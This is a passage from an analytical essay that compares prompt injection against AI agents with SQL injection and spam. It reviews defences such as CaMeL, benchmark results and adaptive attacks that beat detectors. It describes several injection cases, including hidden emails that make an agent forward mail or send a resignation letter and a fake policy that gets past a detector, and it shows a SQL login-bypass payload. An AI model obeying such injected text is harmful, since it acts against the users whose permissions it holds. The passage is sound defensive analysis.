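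This approach partly answers Newman's objection, since a sandbox can protect a computer from a model that nobody knows how to secure. It gives less protection to the things an agent must be able to use. An email assistant needs access to the mailbox, so a sandbox would not have stopped it from forwarding its owner's mail after it read the fake invoice reminder. Letting the assistant write only to approved addresses would have prevented this, but it would then have to ask before answering a new customer. Pirch and colleagues also found no reliable counterpart to Data Execution Prevention, because a model processes data and instructions as the same kind of text.

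### What the big companies can impose

Companies that run agents on their own servers have more control than Microsoft had in 2003. They can replace a model for all their users at once, whereas Slammer spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier. They can also run each task in a sandbox and grant it only the permissions it needs. The makers of operating systems could require agents to ask before using files or messages, as phone apps must, but users would get tired of the requests and many would approve everything.

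Competition rewards agents that work immediately with everything. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, yet within five months it was the sixth most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, measured by stars from users. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. Microsoft left XP's firewall off for much the same reason. In 2025 Anthropic released a data analysis feature for its assistant Claude and warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending them information. The company advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected, which left much of the protection to the customer.

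Safer products have attracted less interest. In May 2026 IronClaw, one of the safer products, had about 12,000 stars on GitHub, compared with 366,000 for OpenClaw. Stars are a poor measure of use, and IronClaw was newer, but the difference gives developers little reason to put security first.

Large business customers could change that, as they helped do at Microsoft, by refusing to buy agents without sandboxes and narrow permissions. They would have less influence over open-source agents, which anyone can copy and alter. If OpenClaw's developers turned on a strict sandbox, a user who found it inconvenient could switch it off or install a version without one.

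## SQL injection and prompt injection

Websites once had much the same weakness as today's agents, because their programs mixed strangers' text with commands. In an attack called SQL injection, someone could read or delete a whole database by typing commands into a login form. But a complete fix was available, and most web programmers eventually used it.

### How a parameterised query works

Most websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a login page asks for a name and a password. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text, with the visitor's answers in the gaps. If Anna enters her name and the password "tulip7", the database receives this:

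```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'tulip7'
```

If the database finds a matching row, the site lets her in. Now an attacker enters `admin' --` as the name and "x" as the password:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. In SQL, two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The database finds the administrator's row, and the site logs the attacker in.

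Some programmers try to strip dangerous characters from the input first. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls this brittle, because attackers can often get around it. The alert recommends parameterised queries instead:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends the command with question marks in place of the values. The database parses it and determines that it must compare two columns with two values. The program supplies the values separately, and the database does not look for commands in them. It searches for a user whose name is literally `admin' --`, finds nobody, and the login fails. The programmer doesn't have to foresee the attack, because the command's structure is already fixed and no value can change it.

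### From a hacker magazine to MOVEit

The first known public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998. Its author, Jeff Forristal, had come across the problem while writing about how to break into a Windows server. He later recalled that few websites used full SQL databases at the time (Kerner, 2013, *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*). An IBM research manager told eWeek (2009) that criminals had learned to exploit the flaw widely only in the previous year and a half.

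In June 2004, MySQL, a popular free database, introduced a fix for SQL injection called prepared statements, its form of parameterised queries. Attacks still peaked around 2010, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), because few of the websites that relied on SQL had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade.

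The NCSC credits the later decline in SQL injection to better defaults, which came after years of breaches. Many programmers now build websites on frameworks, which provide ready-made code for common tasks. When a programmer writes an ordinary line of code to look up the user named Anna, the framework writes the parameterised query. AI coding tools may make such queries more common. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compared programming answers by people and by language models, and found that the models almost always used parameters, while a substantial fraction of the human answers still joined the user's input to the command.

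How common SQL injection is today depends on the measure. The NCSC says it is now rare in websites. But MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks kinds of flaw by how often they are reported and how severe they are, puts it second, up from third a year earlier. A flaw in an obscure add-on counts as much in this ranking as one in a popular product. Known attacks are much rarer than reported flaws. Only four of the SQL injection flaws behind the ranking were in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and a companion analysis by MITRE (2025) leaves SQL injection out of its top ten weaknesses for that catalogue. MITRE suggests that the difference may be partly because scanning tools find some kinds of flaw easily.

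One overlooked query can still do enormous damage. In 2023 the ransomware gang Clop used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer product, to steal data from organisations that used it. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* puts the gang's earnings at up to $100 million. The attack came nineteen years after MySQL introduced prepared statements. A parameterised query completely fixes the command it replaces, but somebody has to find and replace each unsafe command in old code.

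Language models have also brought SQL injection back in a new form. Some companies let a chatbot turn a visitor's question into SQL and run it. Parameters are little help if the visitor can get the model to write a different command. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose database account could open every table and run any kind of command, so a visitor could do the same by asking in plain language.

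### The NCSC's argument about the next token

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because developers make the same mistake of joining trusted instructions to untrusted text. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) says that the analogy describes the attack but is a poor guide to preventing it.

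The fullest case against the analogy is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. In its example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for an interview. This looks like SQL injection because the model treats the candidate's data as an instruction.

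But a database carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query, so engineers could build a barrier between the two. A language model only predicts the next token, a short fragment of text, from the tokens so far. A developer can add a label telling the model to treat the CV as data, but the label is just more text that influences the prediction. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

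Filters and training can make a model ignore hidden instructions more often, but Willison argues that even stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. Suppose a model ignores 99 in 100 hidden instructions and an attacker sends 200 differently worded emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives the NCSC's argument a mathematical form. It proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same internal space and has no enforced separation between them. The proof leaves open whether anyone could design a useful model with such a separation.

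### The confused deputy

David C thinks developers would do better to compare prompt injection to another old problem, the confused deputy. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

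Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. The debugging information replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler had permissions from both Tymshare and the customer and could not specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and permits its use. The customer gives the compiler a key to the output file instead of a name. A customer without a key to the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

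An email assistant is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's message and acts with its owner's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody can reliably make them keep their permissions apart, the way Tymshare's engineers could with the compiler. He advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the job.

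He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that reads someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. According to The Record, even the rule's proposer admitted that it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

### A boundary outside the model

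The NCSC's argument shows that a model cannot be trusted to separate instructions from data. It leaves open whether the code around the model could do it instead, and David C himself recommends researching this approach.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early design that divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out that an assistant built this way can follow the right plan and still act on data an attacker has changed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has tampered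 with them, it may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document to the wrong person.

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap. It handles Bob's document in five steps.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the notes or any other untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
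2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code and not a model, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the answer under a name that the program can use, but the planning model never sees the answer itself.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so the address carries the tag of the notes.
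5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might allow the assistant to send documents only to trusted addresses. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

The planning model's program resembles a parameterised query, because its structure is fixed before any untrusted text arrives. That fixed structure would have stopped the fake invoice reminder, which told an assistant to forward its owner's mail. The owner had asked for a summary of new messages, and a program for that task has no step that sends anything. The hidden line could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary. A parameterised query doesn't carry this risk, because the values can't change how the database compares them.

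*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL depends heavily on the policy checks in the last step. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but when they were off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which gave an attacker the control that CaMeL was designed to prevent.

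### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts. Researchers run the tasks once normally and once with hidden instructions in the text the agent reads. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 models with freely available weights, 13 of them small. The table includes the paper's own design, CapLite, and Progent, in which the agent's model writes rules about permitted actions and ordinary code enforces them.

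| Agent | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 16.7% to 0.14%, and 17 of the 20 attacks that still succeeded were on a single model. But agents with CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as undefended ones and used over three times as many tokens, which determine much of the cost of running a model. Small models are part of the reason, since many could not write a working program. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a usable program.

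CapLite avoids this problem because the model doesn't write security rules. Before reading anything except the user's request, the model commits to a list of actions that change something, such as sending an email or paying a bill. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the request contains the recipient, the amount and similar details. If a user asks to pay a friend £40 and gives the account number, hidden text cannot change the amount or the account. If the number appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The test counted every such question as a failure, so CapLite may be somewhat more useful in practice than the table suggests. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an attacker might still influence what the friend reads.

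Other tests of CaMeL also found strong security and low usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The SecureClaw system, which keeps the usual cycle of choosing one action at a time, completed 59 and still stopped nearly all attacks. Progent did much better in *Bounded Agents* (2026) than in the tests by Xu and colleagues. No attack on it succeeded, and it completed about 60% of the banking tasks and 88% of the office tasks while under attack. Results therefore depend heavily on the model and the set-up as well as on the design.

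AgentDojo may also make agents look safer than they are. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model without any defence resisted all the selected AgentDojo attacks, but 17.5% of newly written attacks succeeded against it. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% of the attacks, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. Many companies would probably prefer PromptArmor, although it offers no guarantee against an attacker who keeps trying.

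*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that the usual benchmarks contain few tasks that require an agent to change its plan. Such benchmarks favour designs with a fixed plan, so CaMeL's usefulness in ordinary work could be lower still.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks by building agents for a single purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

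| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Steer a user into requesting the wrong action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misjudged |
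| Dual model | A planning model refers to untrusted text by name without seeing it | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value, unless a further check catches it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Hide instructions in the material that remains |

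CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds tags and policies as a further check. The recruiter in David C's example could use map-reduce. A separate model would read each CV and return only a few predefined facts, such as years of experience, and ordinary code would rank the candidates. A dishonest candidate could still exaggerate his own experience, as he could without AI, but he could not lower a rival's score.

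Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten such applications and find that security measures reduce an agent's usefulness more when it needs more freedom. A shop's chatbot can remain useful while choosing only from a list of actions. For a programming assistant, the safest design converts outside documentation into a strict format, which might limit function names to 30 characters. This removes the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models.

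### Agents that use screens, shells and web pages

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning. The effect of "send this document to this address" is clear from the command, but a click at a certain point on a screen might close a window or make a purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model's program had to cover everything that might appear, so it averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test.

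An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could influence which branch the agent took. Most plans include a step that closes cookie notices on websites. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen directed the agent to it. The agent then clicked through to the attacker's site while following its own plan. The researchers tried to catch such tricks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by using a second model, but they also built attacks targeting the weaknesses of each check.

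Results were worse for agents that type commands into an operating system's shell, which can do almost anything on the computer. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to such agents. Neither defence clearly reduced the success rate of attacks, and Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by about two thirds or more on three of four models. *INFUSE* draws this conclusion only about its own adaptations, so better ones might work.

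The most encouraging results come from web browsing. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a browser already has information about what each part of a page can do and often where it came from. For instance, a link can open another page, while a paragraph of text can do nothing. His system, INTACT, shows the model one element of the page at a time and lets it act only on that element. A sentence in an advertisement therefore cannot lead the agent to press the shop's payment button.

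In a test on 1,091 real web pages with added attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could only produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks, far fewer than CaMeL did on AgentDojo, although the two tests are not directly comparable. INTACT is designed for websites whose owners are honest, so it would not protect a user from a fake shop.

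### Tasks that need a stranger's instructions

Some useful tasks require an agent to take instructions from a document. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the file has to determine the recipient and the amount. The tags can record that both came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment of this kind, and that several independently built systems fail on the same few cases. It concludes that these failures show a limit of tracking where data comes from, rather than a weakness of one design.

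A fixed plan also rules out work in which each discovery determines the next step. A programmer investigating a fault, for example, reads an error message, looks up its meaning and then decides what to try. An agent that may not change its plan after reading outside text cannot work this way. If it asked the user to approve every change, the user would tire of the requests, as users do of other permission requests. Willison counts this fatigue among the main unsolved problems with CaMeL. He also worries that users would have to write and maintain security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades in the field.

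Even a complete separation of instructions and data would not solve every security problem with agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that websites still had to decide who could see which records after they adopted parameterised queries. Agents that pass tasks to one another have the same problem with permissions, even when nobody attacks them.

### Whether safe designs could become the default

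Parameterised queries did the same job as the unsafe ones, so framework makers could make them the default without removing any features. Programmers who used the frameworks also had less SQL to write. All three conditions therefore held for new code: the fix worked, framework makers could build it in, and a safer framework was also a better product. Nobody could change old code in the same way, which is why a product like MOVEit could still contain the flaw in 2023.

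A few companies make the toolkits and browsers that many agents run on, so they could spread a safe design in the same way. Some of the preparation would be easy. CaMeL's planning model has to be given the format of a tool's results in advance, which many tool descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes adding this information as a modest, one-time task for developers. Toolkits could also come with ready-made policies, so users would not have to write their own.

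There is little evidence so far that companies have adopted full designs of this kind. Google's Chrome takes a partial measure by hiding sections of a page from its agent if they come from sites unrelated to the task. Iqbal found that this kind of check misses a lot, because browsers attribute material to the main site when an outside company's program inserts it. In his test, browsers misattributed 58.7% of the elements from outside companies. He did not want to depend on website owners for better labels, because they have been slow to adopt older protections.

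The incentive to fix an agent's list of allowed actions in advance is strongest when the agent has a narrow job. A bank whose assistant only shows balances and makes transfers to saved payees loses little by doing this, and it avoids a whole class of fraud. The maker of a general-purpose assistant loses much more. If the assistant refuses half of what customers ask, they can switch to a competitor that relies on a filter and completes nearly everything. The maker is therefore more likely to put safeguards on a few dangerous actions, such as payments and messages to new recipients, and let the model decide when to take the others.

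## Email spam and phishing

Nobody has stopped spam, but most people see little of it because a few large mail providers filter it out. Makers of general-purpose agents mostly hope to contain prompt injection the same way, with filters and training that catch nearly all attacks. The history of email suggests how well this can work and which kinds of attack will still get through.

### How mail providers filter spam

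A statistical filter compares each new message with mail that people have already labelled as spam or genuine. If the word "pills" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 40. The filter combines many such clues, including the links and the sender's record, and hides the message if the total passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more spam but also hides more genuine mail.

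Spammers adapted to each new defence. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that spammers responded to filters by automatically varying the wording of every message. When mail servers began blocking the addresses of known spammers, the spammers sent their mail through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. By 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

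Large providers have an advantage in filtering spam because they see the same campaign arrive in many mailboxes. Once some users report it, the filter can hide the remaining copies. Kanich and colleagues tested several filters by adding their own accounts to a botnet's mailing lists. Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 of the botnet's pharmacy advertisements into the inbox, Yahoo let in about 2, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on a slightly permissive setting, let in 131 per 100,000. The test covered one botnet for a few weeks, so it is weak evidence about which provider was best. But many small mail domains seemed to have no effective defence.

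In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023), Google's product manager for Gmail security, reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, malicious software and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. It blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures describe the same mail, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through.

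### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

Filters also made spam less profitable. To find out how much spammers earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, whose operators passed instructions to hijacked computers through intermediate machines. They ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale but took no payment details.

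| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Each sale took 12.4 million messages, which would have cost about $990 to send at the going rate of a little under $80 per million. The researchers therefore suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves. They estimate that the whole botnet could have sold $3.5 million worth of pharmacy goods a year, but warn against applying the result to other campaigns. If margins were as thin as they seem, spammers were vulnerable to anything that raised their costs.

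### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of a spammer's business that would be most expensive to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders. One advertisement for Viagra led to a site with a Russian domain name, a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

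Spammers could easily replace a domain name or a web host, since a new domain name cost as little as a dollar and hijacked computers that could host a website were plentiful. Banks were harder to replace, because few accepted such risky customers and opening a new account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers.

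Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that much spam sells nothing directly. As an early success, it reported that the parent company of a Latvian bank in the study had confirmed dropping the customer concerned.

Card networks and brand owners soon tried this on a larger scale. Visa tightened its rules in 2011. Brand owners bought counterfeits undercover to identify the sellers' banks, then complained to the card networks, which could fine those banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that a focused campaign had nearly wiped out counterfeit software sales by credit card. Less careful efforts against pharmacies did less damage, though some programmes closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment.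 A seller who lost a bank account could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks hold back part of a risky customer's revenue for months to cover refunds.

### Checking who sent a message

Filtering is easier if the sender's address is genuine, but the original mail protocols did not check this. An email has two sender addresses, one that mail servers use for delivery problems and one that the reader sees. Engineers later added three checks.

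- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the delivery address and checks whether the message came from a listed server.
- DKIM adds a signature to the message. The receiving server verifies it with a key that the signing domain has published.
- DMARC requires that a domain which passed SPF or DKIM match the domain the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject failed messages, treat them as spam, or do nothing.

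Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass the SPF and DKIM checks with their own domain and still show the reader a bank's address as the sender. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) dates the first version of SPF to 2006 and DMARC to 2015.

Adoption of SPF and DMARC was slow. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined a million popular domains in 2017 and found that, among those that received mail, 53.8% used SPF and only 5.4% used DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed 12 million domains and found SPF on 56.5%. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), mail administrators blamed the slow adoption on technical flaws. If someone forwards a message, SPF fails because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list. A mailing list that adds a line to the text breaks the DKIM signature. An administrator who asked receivers to reject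 messages that failed these checks could therefore lose genuine mail.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to authenticate their email. Google applied this rule from February 2024 to anyone who sent at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail, and also required them to offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints below a set rate. In 2022 Google had already begun requiring some form of authentication from all senders, and Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

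The 2024 rules further reduced unauthenticated email. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by the email authentication company Valimail, cites Google figures showing that unauthenticated messages fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024. If both figures describe the same drop, about 143 billion such messages still arrived that year. Valimail also counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns that Gmail may reject messages that break them.

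These figures measure compliance and don't show whether fraud fell. Criminals can register their own domains and authenticate every message they send from them. Authentication mainly stops them from using somebody else's domain, and it lets providers judge each domain by the mail previously sent from it.

### What concentration costs independent mail servers

Google and Yahoo could impose these rules because most senders need to reach Gmail and Yahoo users. People who run their own mail servers must comply too. Ville de Montréal told the city's senders in *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* that some of the measures applied to everyone who emails these providers, regardless of volume.

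Publishing the records costs nothing, but somebody has to set them up correctly and keep them working. A small server also sends too little mail to build much of a reputation, and it may inherit a bad one if a hijacked computer used its address before. One list of blocked addresses contained 4 to 6 million entries in 2008. If Gmail wrongly hides mail from a large company, thousands of customers may complain, but the owner of a small server may not learn that his messages went to spam. The total harm is hard to measure because an owner who gives up and moves to Gmail looks like any other new customer.

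### The fraud that filters miss

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked account, and asks an employee to send money to a new bank account. According to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, these scams cost victims $3 billion in 2025, more than any other crime except investment fraud. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) lists business email compromise among the crimes that have surged over the last three years. CyberScoop reports that victims sent most of the money by wire transfer.

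Such a message is hard for a filter to detect. It may contain no link or attachment, it reads like ordinary business email, and the criminal may send only one. If it comes from a supplier's hijacked account, it also passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

Email met two of the three conditions for lasting improvement, because large providers could impose their defences and gained users by doing so. It did not meet the third, because no defence worked against every attacker who adapted. Spam became tolerable anyway because filters catch most bulk mail, and most of what they miss does no harm unless the reader responds.

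### How OpenAI trains its agent against attacks

OpenAI expects prompt injection to follow a similar course. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser whose built-in agent can click and type in its user's accounts. Google takes a similar view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), where a member of its AI security team writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

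OpenAI's method automates the contest between spammers and filters.

1. A language model in the role of attacker writes an injection, for instance an email with instructions for the agent.
2. A simulator runs the agent on that email and returns a record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, repeats the simulation several times, and submits a final version.
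4. OpenAI trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that work.
5. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the successful attacks. It also uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

In one attack found this way, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

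OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers. Its attacker model can read the agent's private reasoning, and the company can send a retrained agent to every user, as it did after finding a new class of attacks in late 2025. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such defences survive a determined attacker. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that most developers test against a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first and keeps trying.

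Researchers attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from a model. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attempts, scored the results, and kept and modified the most promising attempts. For most of the injection tests, a language model rewrote the attempts using feedback from earlier ones. These tests used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDojo benchmark.

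| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
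| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the researchers measured rates as low as 1% for the first two defences. One injection that got past the Protect AI detector cited a company policy requiring employees to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. It reads like a normal office instruction, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block genuine mail. Business email compromise is hard to filter for the same reason.

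The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. As a group, the contestants beat all 40 challenges, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset.

These rates are the share of scenarios that an attacker could eventually break with plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score. They are not the chance that a single malicious email will work. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Spam filters provide roughly the same protection, but the low attack success rates that developers had reported suggested much stronger defenses.

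### When more training makes an agent weaker

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of the attack-and-retrain method. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies.

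The copy trained on more examples resisted attacks less well in three of the four set-ups. At worst, it obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers think this happened partly because an attack tool that finds a trick tends to repeat it in different words, so the model learns to resist a few tricks very thoroughly.

The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. This test was demanding because the researchers had picked tasks in which simple attacks worked on the unprotected model. One retrained model also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before retraining.

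These results come from small models and may not carry over to the largest ones. But they suggest that training against attacks can help a lot if the attacks are varied, and that the number of attacks a company has trained against is a poor measure of its agent's security.

### Prompt injections on the public web

Real attacks have so far been much cruder than laboratory ones. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for known prompt injection patterns. It used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Many of the injections were harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, or attempts to influence search results.

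Some prompt injections on public web pages were malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google describing pages with commands to delete every file on the user's computer, though Google thought these attacks were unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A search of public pages for known patterns would miss new techniques and any injections in private email or shared documents.

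Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, a sign of more organised activity. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, reported its first real case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Like early spam, the attack aimed to put advertising in front of people.

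### Why one miss costs more

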